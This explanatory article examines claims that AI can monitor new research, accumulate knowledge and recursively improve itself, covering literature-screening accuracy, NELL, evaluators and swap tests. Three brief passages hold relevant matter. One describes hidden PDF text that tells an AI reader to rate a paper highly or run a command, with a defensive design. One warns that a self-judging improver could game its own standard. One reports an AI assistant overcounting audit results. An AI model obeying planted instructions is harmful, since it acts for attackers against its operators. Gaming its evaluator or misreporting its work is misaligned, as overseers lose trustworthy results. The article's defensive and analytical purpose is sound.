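# AI systems that monitor new research, accumulate knowledge and improve their own algorithms

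## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

Language models, AI systems that generate text and code, now do several jobs that used to belong to researchers. They search new papers and datasets, keep notes on what they find, and write programs and run experiments on them. Some of those programs train AI models. Many people therefore claim that AI can follow research as it appears, store what it learns, and use it to write better algorithms, including the ones it runs on. The end point of the idea is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same.

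The weak form of the claim is that AI helps people keep up with research and tune their algorithms. The strong form is that one system reads everything, never stops learning and rewrites its own algorithms, getting better at rewriting them. Few people dispute the weak form. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers at the AI company Anthropic already use AI to write more than 80% of the code for their AI systems, though they have to check it line by line.

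People often present evidence for the weak form as evidence for the strong one. Researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, directly rewrite the internal numbers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model. Qwen's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Xataka pointed out that one model had changed a different one, towards a goal the researchers chose, and that the change let Qwen use a skill it already had but could not use because its reasoning got stuck in loops. In a talk also covered by Xataka, Richard Socher, chief executive of the start-up Recursive, called using AI to write code or train a smaller model "very weak" forms of self-improvement. In Socher's full form, the AI has access to everything that shapes it, from the training data to what happens after release, while humans still set the goals.

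### Where the strong form comes from

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The argument starts from a machine already past human level and doesn't explain how to build one. Later versions start before that point. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI" in the 2000s treated a growing capacity to improve, rather than better performance on tasks, as the key property, while Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the rewrite helps. In a later paper, Yudkowsky recast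 Good's argument as a question about growth, asking what return a mind gets when it reinvests its thinking in itself.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a recent and much more concrete version. In its January 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that keeps training. Its weights change every day, and each day's version trains on data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, while its predecessor could double it. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Agent-2 learns mostly from synthetic data, recordings of people at work and practice tasks, and little from reading other people's new research, so even this strong scenario leaves out part of the popular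 claim.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop could also run through a mixture of agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. By the same reasoning, AI doing a larger share of research labour does not show that such a cycle exists.

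### The parts of the system

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs, first on a very large body of text and then on practice tasks. Developers normally don't change the weights after release. The training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff, so the model has no information about later papers unless they appear in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time.

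*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), defines an agent as a model that works in a loop, observing the results of its actions and choosing new ones until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is the instructions, tools, code and stored notes around the model that make this loop possible. Since a harness consists of ordinary text and code, an agent can edit its own. The evaluator is whatever judges the quality of a proposed change, such as a set of software tests, a mathematical proof checker, another model or a person.

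### The loop, with a spam filter

With these parts, the claim is that the system runs a loop of five steps: read, store, propose, test and adopt. Suppose an agent maintains the script that trains a company's spam filter, a small model.

One morning the agent's harness searches the new papers and copies a relevant one into the context window. The paper reports that a classifier gets more accurate if it uses the average of its weights over the last few passes of training. The agent writes a short note on what the paper found, under which conditions, and that nobody has tried it on this filter. It stores the note in its knowledge base, a collection of notes that, unlike the context window, persists between sessions. Next the agent proposes adding the averaging to the training script. The evaluator trains the filter with the old script and with the new one, and scores both versions on emails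 that neither has seen. The old version gets 96.1% right and the new one 96.6%, so the agent adopts the new script, perhaps after a person approves, and updates the note.

The spam filter has improved, but the agent has hardly changed. The strong claim requires the agent itself to improve, through changes to its notes, its harness or its model's weights. The notes are the easiest to change, and could lead the agent to try averaging early the next time it works on another script. The agent could also edit its harness, for instance by adding a rule that every comparison must run three times, which would affect all its later work. The weights would change if the script trained the agent's own model instead of a spam filter.

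Published systems often do try to improve themselves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 52 of them, the improvement loop changed part of the system running it. In 25 it changed a component that the system went on to use, and in 13 it changed a separate target.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, wrote the loop down for robots, in a form that works for software too. They describe each generation k of a system by four things: its weights Θₖ, its harness Hₖ, its store of experience Dₖ, and its improvement procedure Φₖ, which proposes changes and decides which to keep. One round of the loop is then

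(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

The process is recursive because the procedure Φₖ is one of the things it operates on. The agent's rule about running every comparison three times is a small change to Φ, but the averaging trick doesn't change Φ. Zhou and colleagues also require an evaluator outside the system, which the system can't read or alter. If a procedure judged changes to its own judging, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better.

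The test step can go wrong even when the evaluator scores every edit fairly. Suppose the agent tries 99 useless edits and keeps any edit whose score beats the best so far. Scores vary by luck, and if the starting score counts as the first, the i-th score has a 1/i chance of being the highest yet. Adding these chances for the 99 edits gives an average of about 4.2 worthless edits accepted. If luck moves the filter's measured accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the log will show an average gain of about one point (2.51 standard deviations), although the true gain is zero. The final score should therefore come from emails that played no part in choosing between edits.

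### Who checks, and how much the system decides

Chen and colleagues, in the survey, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. One axis is what the system improves:

- its behaviour while in use, including its harness and notes (393 papers)
- its weights, through a training phase on data or rewards that it generates (340)
- its evaluator (318)
- the research process itself, such as the discovery of algorithms (139)

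The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The other axis is how far humans are removed from the process. At one end, a person reviews every change, as Anthropic's developers do when they check code line by line. In the middle, an automatic signal picks the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release. At the other end is a closed loop, where nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the papers fall in the middle. The survey's sample favours recent work, and a single person checked how the papers were sorted. It covers work inside the leading companies only where they have published it, so closed loops could be more common than the count suggests.

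Neither axis shows whether a system carries what it learned in one project into the next. The survey notes this gap and cites work on "scientific amnesia", in which an automated researcher's behaviour improves from one campaign to the next but its knowledge of method does not accumulate.

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a road map that ranks AI systems by how much of their own improvement they direct. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first stage carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At the second it chooses how to upgrade itself. In later stages it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release, and at the fifth it keeps refining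 the methods of improvement themselves. Improvements have to outlast a single task and pass to successor systems. A system that follows a schedule people wrote would rank near the bottom of this scale, even if it scanned every new paper.

The road map gives no timetable. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London called the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense", since a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Kayla Blomquist of Oxford expected a gradual handover, with perhaps no obvious "last" model built by humans. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) already uses the scale, placing its robot system at the first three levels and making no claim to the fifth.

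Reaching the fifth stage would still not prove much about results, because a system could revise its own methods every night without improving. Zhou and colleagues built their own scale, from L0 to L5, whose top level requires an independent evaluator to find that each update brings a larger gain than the one before. They found no robot system in the literature that meets even their basic definition of recursive improvement.

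### What compounding would look like

Compounding means that each improvement makes the next one larger, faster or cheaper. Gains that add up without this effect can look the same on a chart.

Anthropic's November 2026 video for investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), shows how easily accumulating improvements can be confused with accelerating ones. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train the same model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier cuts 100 units to 25. Brown says these multipliers "stack", and that Anthropic's AI, Claude, will be able to find them by itself, faster and faster. Stacking means that the savings multiply, so a fourfold and a twofold saving make an eightfold one. It doesn't imply that each discovery makes the next one easier. That might also be true, because training with less computing power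 leaves more for experiments, but Anthropic is selling shares and has an interest in investors believing it. Diminishing returns count against it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives the sceptics' example, in which ten times the computing power raises reliability from 90% to 99%, and the next tenfold increase raises it only to 99.9%.

The swap test checks this by comparing later rounds with a control that starts without the earlier gains. For the spam-filter agent, one version has the notes and edited harness from ten months of work, and the other is a copy of the agent as it was on the first day. Both get the same unfamiliar training script and the same computing budget, and their results are scored on fresh data. The script has to be unfamiliar because an agent whose notes already contain the answer could win by copying it. In the audit, Chen and colleagues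 disqualified a comparison in one system, SwarmRSI, because the research state it inherited carried parts of the solution into the new tasks.

A single run can't show whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the system being improved changes too. Suppose g(s, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on a system in state s with a fixed budget. The later improver is better if its g(s, I) is higher than the earlier one's at the same s, so testing this requires swapping the improvers while keeping s fixed. An ordinary run only pairs the early improver with the early system and the late improver with the late system. If any improver would gain 0.1 from the early state and 0.8 from the late one, the gain would rise by 0.7 during the run entirely because the state changed.

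Several weaker claims sit below compounding, and each needs its own evidence. The audit counted how many of the 90 studies report it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A higher score on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over rounds | Independent scores across the rounds, not only at the end | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
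| The loop works more than once | At least two full reruns, each with an independent score | 20 of 90 |
| The improver itself got better | A swap test at equal budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
| Gains compound | Repeated swap tests with a growing gap, and the total cost | Not tallied |

An AI assistant did much of the coding behind these counts and seems to have overcounted. In a random sample that humans coded, the share in the first row was 45% rather than 60%, and the share in the third was 14% rather than 22%.

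One of the four swap tests comes from MetaRSI. Its developers made two copies of the same released system and had the original improver work on one and the updated improver on the other. The original produced a gain of 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2, a difference of 2.3. To show compounding, the next update would have to beat its predecessor by more than 2.3 points in the same kind of test, and the one after that by a still larger margin, without costs rising out of control.

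For a system meant to learn by reading, it also matters which part of the agent produced the gain. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes two controls to separate the parts' contributions. One withholds the system's acquired knowledge but keeps the improver. The other freezes the initial improver while everything else continues to improve.

*Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026), an evaluation of AI research agents, includes a comparison close to the first of these, between agents with earlier experience and agents without it. When the experience came from the same task, every model improved on more of the 32 tasks than it declined on. The model Kimi improved on 17 tasks and declined on 10, but its average change was slightly below zero. Experience from other tasks is closer to what an agent would get from reading the literature. With that experience, five models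 improved on more of the 19 target tasks than they declined on, while Gemini and LongCat declined on more than they improved on.

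## Can AI keep up with new research as it appears?

The spam-filter agent found its paper on weight averaging because its harness searched the new papers that morning. To do this every day for a whole field, a system has to discard almost every paper it finds. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, counted 3.9 million scientific publications in 2025, or nearly 11,000 a day. An experienced reviewer screens about two abstracts a minute, so one person would need about 89 hours to screen a single day's publications.

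Most of the evidence on whether AI can filter research papers comes from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question under fixed rules, usually in medicine. Reviewers have already sorted thousands of papers by hand, so researchers can check a model's choices against theirs. Machine-learning papers are less uniform than clinical trials, so the scores may not carry over exactly to an agent looking for better algorithms.

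### From index to alert

*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that performs most of the steps a monitor needs. First, an agent lists alternative terms for each concept that a paper must contain, and the search query requires at least one term from every list. For the spam filter, the query could require "weight averaging" or "model averaging", together with "spam" or "text classification". The system searches titles and abstracts in PubMed (biomedicine), arXiv (preprints, which are papers posted before peer review) and OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research in all fields), then removes duplicates.

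A language model then screens the remaining papers. It receives each title and abstract with the user's criteria, writes a one-sentence reason, and picks one of five labels from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". Only the two lowest labels remove a paper, so doubtful cases move to the next stage, as do papers for which the model fails to answer.

The system then tries publishers, open-access sites and preprint servers in turn for the full text, and compares the opening page with the title to check that it has the right file. The model receives up to the first 400,000 characters and a list of fields to fill in, such as the method or the result. For each field, it must return a value, a word-for-word quotation and a page number. Ordinary code then searches the PDF for the quotation and labels the field "verified" if it finds it. As Xue and colleagues point out, this proves that the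 quotation exists, but not that it supports the value.

To turn this into a monitor, someone has to add a schedule, a list of papers the system has already seen, and an alert, which could be a message to a person or a note in an agent's context window.

### "Real time" usually means batches

The model itself is fast enough. Li and colleagues measured 2.55 seconds and 0.41 cents per abstract for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. With 120 requests running at once, 10,000 abstracts take about three and a half minutes and cost $41. At the same rates, screening every publication of 2025 for one topic would take about a day and cost $16,000. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, cost about 0.05 cents per abstract in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases as an alternative* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025), so screening the 179,000 records that PubMed held for September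 2024 would have cost around $91.

The delays come from the steps around the model. A system that searches an index can't find a paper until the index has added it and the next scheduled search has run. Searching weekly adds an average of three and a half days to the index's own delay. In *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI*, Song, Lian and colleagues (2026) update their own review in monthly batches. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026), a research system, takes in papers in two-month windows, while the *Large Knowledge Model* (2026), a very large store of scientific claims, can add papers one at a time.

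Full texts are harder to get than abstracts. In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) ended up with the full text of 1,012 of the 1,819 papers (56%) that had passed their abstract stage. An agent with only the abstract will often lack the training settings or failed variants it would need to try a method itself.

A single search also misses papers. In *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (2026), Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues describe three groups that searched separately for trials of long COVID treatments. Only about a quarter of the trials turned up in all three searches.

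### Why most alerts can be false

Because relevant papers are rare, a filter that sounds accurate can still produce mostly irrelevant alerts. Suppose 5 of the 500 new papers each day are relevant, and a filter has 95% sensitivity (the share of relevant papers it catches) and 95% specificity (the share of irrelevant papers it rejects). On an average day it catches 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 relevant papers and lets through 495 × 0.05 = 24.75 irrelevant ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are relevant, is 4.75 / 29.5, or 16%.

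In general, with sensitivity s, specificity c and a share r of relevant papers,

precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − c)(1 − r))

When r is small, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would raise the precision in the example only from 16% to 17%, while a specificity of 99% would raise it to 49%. The filter still reduces the number of papers somebody has to look at from 500 to about 30, but it misses one relevant paper every four days.

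A second stage that checks the full text helps a lot. If it also had 95% sensitivity and specificity, and its mistakes were independent of the first stage's, about 4.5 relevant papers and 1.2 irrelevant ones would remain each day, a precision of 78%. The mistakes probably aren't independent if the same model does both stages.

Tran and colleagues took all 6,377 PubMed records for September 2024 that matched the word "diabetes" and looked for randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance. Two people, working separately, found 210. GPT-4o-mini flagged 1,080 records, including all 210 trials, so 19% of the records it flagged were trials. The standard keyword search from Cochrane, which publishes many of medicine's systematic reviews, flagged 2,197 and missed one trial, which used the abbreviation "RCT" and no word beginning with "random". Tran and colleagues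 acknowledge that recognising a trial is an easy task. Deciding whether a new method applies to a particular classifier is harder.

A system called otto-SR did better on a more demanding task. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that it screened 32,357 citations from five reviews with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Graduate-level researchers had almost the same specificity but a sensitivity of only 81.7%, so they missed nearly one relevant paper in five. The table applies these error rates to the invented stream of 500 papers, on the generous assumption that they would stay the same.

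| Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Relevant alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane keyword search | 99.5% | 67.8% | 5.0 | 159.4 | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 85.9% | 5.0 | 69.8 | 7% |
| Invented example | 95% | 95% | 4.8 | 24.8 | 16% |
| Graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% | 4.1 | 9.4 | 30% |
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 4.8 | 10.4 | 32% |

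Li and colleagues tested eleven recent models on three topics in materials science, using 200 to 440 expert-labelled papers per topic. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The best model scored 0.96 to 0.98, and seven of the eleven stayed above 0.90 on all three topics. If only one paper in a hundred were relevant, three out of four alerts would still be false for a model with 0.97 sensitivity and specificity.

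Finding every relevant paper is also harder than the headline numbers suggest. Zabaleta and Lin collected 42,981 records for a real review and labelled 2,000 by hand. They then combined votes from several open-weight models and chose the most precise combination that missed no relevant records in their evaluation set. Of the records it flagged there, 27.5% were relevant. On the other 40,981 records, it left 4,165 for people to check, which cut the manual work by about 90%.

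They also checked a random sample of 500 rejected records and found 2 relevant ones (0.4%). The combination had rejected 36,816 records, so at the same rate it would have missed about 147 relevant papers, compared with the 1,767 it found. Its sensitivity would then be around 92% instead of 100%. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the number of missed papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 500.

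Tuning a model's instructions on the test data also makes results look too good. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (June 2026), Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies covering 440 tests. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers didn't report setting the test data aside before tuning the instructions. Xue and colleagues say they refined ReviewPilot's screening using scores from the same 5,614 records on which they report its results. Even so, its macro F1, which combines precision and sensitivity for both included and excluded papers, reached only 0.776 out of 1.

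### What a model gets out of a paper

After screening, the system has to work out what each paper found. Zabaleta and Lin's results are much worse for this step. Their best open-weight models got the publication year right 97% of the time, but when the models classified a paper's computational approach, the overlap between their labels and the human ones was only 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. For open-ended information, the best models recovered 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that human readers had written down.

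The information the models extracted was often correct. Precision reached 92% for results and 82% for limitations, though only in set-ups that extracted very little. A summary from such a system can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of the paper. When Meta's Llama 3.3-70B ran all the stages, 33 papers reached the extraction stage, and the model filled in every field correctly for 4 of them.

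otto-SR looks far better at first sight. It got 93.1% of 4,495 data points right, and human researchers got 79.7%. But data points in medical reviews tend to be specific items, such as the number of patients in each group, and a reader can check them against one place in the text. Newer models may also have closed part of the gap, since Llama 3.3 is an old one by now.

The open-ended fields matter most for an agent that improves algorithms. The note on weight averaging was useful because it recorded the conditions under which the method worked. An agent that recovers only a quarter of the limitations will often try a method under conditions where the paper already reported that it fails.

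When a model is given the text of a paper, invented content seems to be less of a problem than missing content. The Large Knowledge Model extracted claims from 100 papers, and experts confirmed that 0.97% of the claims were hallucinated, meaning that the paper did not support them. The experts checked only claims that an AI judge had flagged, so the true rate could be higher. Typical errors were a correct number attached to the wrong thing or an effect reported in the wrong direction.

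### Answers across many papers

People who follow a field usually want an answer that draws on several papers. OpenScholar, by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), answers questions by searching the text of 45 million open-access papers. It drafts an answer from the passages it finds, criticises and revises the draft, and cites the papers it used. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes OpenScholar's index, which holds short snippets of full text as well as abstracts.

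The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) describes a test of OpenScholar on a benchmark of 3,000 questions and 250 long answers by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience. Sixteen scientists compared AI answers with ones that subject experts had written. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time, and 70% of the time when its search and citation process ran with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. They preferred GPT-4o's own answers, produced without OpenScholar, only 32% of the time.

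The last two numbers are the most informative because the model is the same in both, so the 38-point difference comes from the search and citation process around it. The comparison measures what scientists preferred, though, which can differ from what is correct. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar outperformed GPT-4o by 6.1% on correctness and PaperQA2, an earlier research tool, by 5.5%. The developers don't think such systems can fully automate the job.

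OpenScholar answers questions on request and does not send alerts. Its answers can include a new paper only once the paper is in its collection or in the search results it receives, so it depends on the same updates as a monitoring system.

### Reviews that are meant to stay up to date

Since 2014, medical researchers have been trying to keep reviews current through living systematic reviews, in which reviewers keep searching for new studies and update the conclusions as evidence arrives. Natarajan and colleagues cite work showing that a study's results typically take 2.5 to 6.5 years to reach a published review. Within two years of publication, 23% of reviews are missing evidence that could change their conclusions.

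AI can find a lot of that evidence. otto-SR's developers used it to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. After two people checked every discrepancy, the new data made an effect statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one.

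The accuracy of AI screening can vary from one update to the next. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model to screen* (2025), Homiar, Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4o on successive updates of a real living review. It found between 58% and 100% of the records that people had kept after reading the abstracts. It also found every study that people still considered eligible after reading the full text, so many of the records it missed would have been excluded later anyway.

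Living reviews often fall out of date for reasons that have little to do with reading new studies. Of Cochrane's 25 living reviews on COVID-19, just over half never got an update, and only four got more than one. A survey of 76 living reviews found a median of two versions each. Of those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. Natarajan and colleagues attribute this to workload, a shortage of long-term funding, and a publication process that wasn't built for constant revision. By contrast, the Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, and the review grew from 44 studies to 924 trials.

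The available tools don't help much with keeping reviews up to date. Song and colleagues found 24 studies that used AI or partly automated tools in living reviews. The studies used 20 tools to extract data and judge study quality, but only one AI tool to publish an update. Where the studies measured sensitivity, it averaged 96%, but precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2% precision, a person reads 500 papers to find one relevant paper.

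Frequent updates also raise the risk of false positives. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and the reviewers test for an effect at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data. The chance that at least one test comes out positive is about 14%. Methods such as trial sequential analysis correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at the early tests. The correction matters most when a result triggers a decision, as it does for an agent that adopts a technique as soon as its notes look convincing enough.

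### When the input is bad

Everything so far assumes that the papers are worth reading. Screening checks only a paper's subject, so a fraudulent paper on weight averaging passes as easily as a sound one.

Invented citations are the easiest problem to catch, because a monitor can look up each reference in an index and drop those that don't exist. The University of Washington team found that GPT-4o on its own made up between 78% and 90% of its research citations, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts. A lookup won't catch real papers that don't support the claim, so a person or another model has to read the cited passage. The lookup is also worth running on the reference lists of new papers, since some may have been written with a model that invents references.

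To handle retractions, a monitor must recheck papers whose claims it has already stored, because journals usually retract a paper months or years after publishing it. It must also track which of its notes depend on each paper. When a researcher corrects a record in ReviewPilot, the system marks later results that depend on that record as outdated. A retraction notice could trigger the same process.

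Many more papers are weak but not wrong enough to retract. Reviewers handle these by rating the risk of bias, that is, how likely a study's design is to have distorted its result. otto-SR agreed closely with the reference ratings on 345 studies, with agreement scores of 0.98 and 0.95 on two rating scales, where 1 is complete agreement, and 0.74 on a third. But human ratings aren't very stable. When a living review of psoriasis treatments switched to a revised version of its rating tool, 45% of the trials changed category for one outcome and 60% for another. In a living review of COVID-19 treatments, only 7% of the conference abstracts met high reporting standards, and including the abstracts changed the estimated effects in more than half of the comparisons.

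AI-written papers add to the volume, and some report fabricated results. Suppose five such papers a day join the hypothetical stream of 500, all seem relevant, and the filter passes them at the same rate as genuine relevant papers. The share of alerts worth reading falls from 16% to 14% at 95% specificity, and from 49% to 33% at 99% specificity. The drop is larger at 99% because fewer irrelevant papers get through, so the fabricated ones make up more of the alerts. Whether AI wrote the text is a poor guide to a paper's quality, because careful researchers also use AI to write.

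An agent that works on algorithms is better protected against bad papers than a medical reviewer is, because it can run the method. If the averaging trick were fabricated, the spam filter's accuracy wouldn't improve, and the agent would have wasted only one training run. This protection weakens as bad papers multiply, because each useless idea the agent tests is another chance for one to score well by luck.

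Someone can plant instructions for AI systems in a PDF where human readers won't notice them, for instance in white letters on a white page. The planted text might tell a system to rate the paper highly or to run a certain command. The model receives the paper's text together with the operator's instructions and can't reliably tell which of the two an order came from. A quotation check will mark the planted sentence as verified, because it really is in the PDF. Testing the paper's method comes too late if the agent has already run the command. A safer design gives the model that reads papers no tools and lets it pass only numbers and fixed categories to the agent that edits code. Planted text could still falsify an entry, but it couldn't give the second agent an order.

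## Can AI turn what it reads into knowledge that lasts?

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to build a system that turns what it reads into lasting knowledge long before language models could write notes. According to Mitchell's *Never Ending Language Learning*, they started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) on 12 January 2010, and it was meant to run continuously and indefinitely. Every day it had to extract more facts from the web and learn to read better than the day before. NELL ran for more than eight years and had most of the problems that AI systems with stored notes have today.

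### A program that read the web for years

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of NELL. The developers gave it 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL then searched 500 million web pages for more examples.

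Four learning programs did this in different ways. One learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Another learned the layout of lists and tables on particular websites. A third used the form of the words, such as their endings and capital letters. The last derived rules from facts already in the knowledge base, such as the rule that an athlete who plays for a team also plays in that team's league.

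NELL accepted a candidate fact as a "belief" if one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs proposed it with lower probabilities. The phrase learner gave each candidate a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of phrases that had picked it out, so NELL accepted a fact from this program alone only if at least four phrases had picked it out (0.94).

Accepted beliefs became training examples for the next round, so errors could spread. To limit this, the developers made the programs constrain one another. They specified for NELL which categories exclude each other (a beverage couldn't also be a city) and what kinds of things each relation connects. They also picked programs that make different mistakes. If two programs are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time.

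After 67 days NELL had 242,453 beliefs, and Carlson and colleagues estimated that 74% of them were correct. Accuracy fell during the run, from 90% for beliefs added in the first third to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. NELL added about the same number of beliefs in each period, so the number of wrong additions rose from roughly 9,000 to 33,000. Each period's estimate comes from a sample of only 100 beliefs and could be off by ten points, but that isn't enough to explain the decline.

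Part of the decline came from NELL learning the easy facts first, but its mistakes also led to more mistakes. NELL had correctly filed "cookies" under baked goods. Its phrase learner then found the word in sentences about web browsers and picked up "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good. That phrase produced the candidate "persistent cookies". The program that looks at word forms supported it because it ended in "cookies", and NELL accepted it. The two programs were supposed to err independently, but both had learned from the belief that cookies are baked goods. This version of NELL also never removed a belief it had accepted.

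Spam from gambling websites made things worse by filling the card games category with strings like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". None of the 25 card games that judges sampled from the last period was correct.

### What the extra years added

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) reports that by November 2014 NELL had 89 million beliefs but held only 2 million of them with high confidence. By then it could also delete beliefs.

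Mitchell and colleagues tested whether NELL's accumulated knowledge improved its reading. They took copies of the knowledge base from ten dates, retrained NELL on each copy, and had every version read the same text. People then judged about 11,000 of the extracted facts. Accuracy rose gradually from the earliest version to the latest. The latest version was 85% accurate across its ten most confident new predictions for each of 31 categories and relations. Because every version read the same text, the rise is good evidence that stored knowledge improved later reading.

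NELL's knowledge base included human corrections, so its results don't show that it taught itself. One early version did better than most later ones, right after people supplied 31% of all the feedback NELL would receive by 2014. The developers had planned on 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. Over 58 months, people marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong, which is about 1,470 a month and roughly one correction for every thousand beliefs.

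Some errors survived anyway. NELL became confident that phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", were sports team positions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such a system can check whether its beliefs agree with one another and with what it reads, but not whether they are true. They leave open under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct.

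Growth in high-confidence beliefs slowed as well. NELL had found most country names in its first few hundred rounds but kept searching for more, since it had no good way to detect that a category was nearly complete. It reached about 120 million beliefs by 2018. In September 2023, the newest facts on its home page were from September 2018, and those on its Twitter feed were from February 2019.

### Notes that a language model rewrites

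Continuous Knowledge Metabolism, by Tao and colleagues, does a similar job with a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It keeps text files of notes on a research topic, rather than single facts, and uses them to suggest what researchers should try next.

The system starts with up to 48 older papers on the topic. For each one, the model notes the method, main findings, datasets and open questions, then sorts these notes into files by sub-theme. The system then goes through newer papers in two-month windows of up to 96 papers each. The model edits the files in a single pass, without rereading the older papers. It adds new claims, attaches new evidence to the claims it supports, and tags contradictions.

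The tags matter because a summary that the model keeps rewriting tends to lose disagreements between findings. Suppose the spam-filter agent's notes record that weight averaging makes classifiers more accurate, and a new paper finds no effect on very short texts. A summary might reduce this to "averaging sometimes helps", which is of little use. If the notes keep both findings and their conditions, the agent can check how long its emails are to see which finding applies.

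At the end of each window, the model writes roughly three hypotheses. It works from the current notes and a summary of how they have changed, and it also sees its earlier hypotheses so that it doesn't repeat them. Each hypothesis includes a problem, a change to an existing method, a baseline to beat and the result that would support it.

Tao and colleagues ran this on 50 machine-learning topics over six windows from 2024 and 2025. A hypothesis counted as a hit if a later paper pursued much the same idea. They compared the system with a one-shot baseline, which puts all the papers from a window into one prompt and asks for hypotheses. They also tried a more elaborate version of the system that labels every change in the notes, for example as a contradiction or a newly filled gap. Tokens in the table are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

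| Version | Hypotheses per topic | Share that hit | Topics with a hit | Tokens per topic | Originality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving notes | 17.3 | 5.8% | 36 of 50 | 0.51 million | 4.2 |
| One-shot baseline | 13.7 | 3.0% | 15 of 50 | 5.93 million | 4.8 |
| Notes with labelled changes | 17.8 | 1.4% | 11 of 50 | 5.87 million | 5.6 |

The evolving notes did better than the baseline at about a twelfth of its token cost, or around $3 a topic, but more than nine in ten of the hypotheses missed. Counting the topics with at least one hit also overstates the gap, because the system with evolving notes produced 17.3 hypotheses per topic and the baseline only 13.7. If each hypothesis had an independent 5.8% chance of hitting, 17.3 per topic would produce at least one hit on 64% of topics (1 − 0.942^17.3), or about 32 of the 50, while 13.7 per topic would do so on about 28. The share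 of hypotheses that hit is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the evolving notes did about twice as well.

An AI judge gave the highest originality scores to the version with the lowest hit rate, and the lowest scores to the version with the highest hit rate. An original idea that nobody takes up within two years counts as a miss, so a low hit rate doesn't prove that the ideas were bad.

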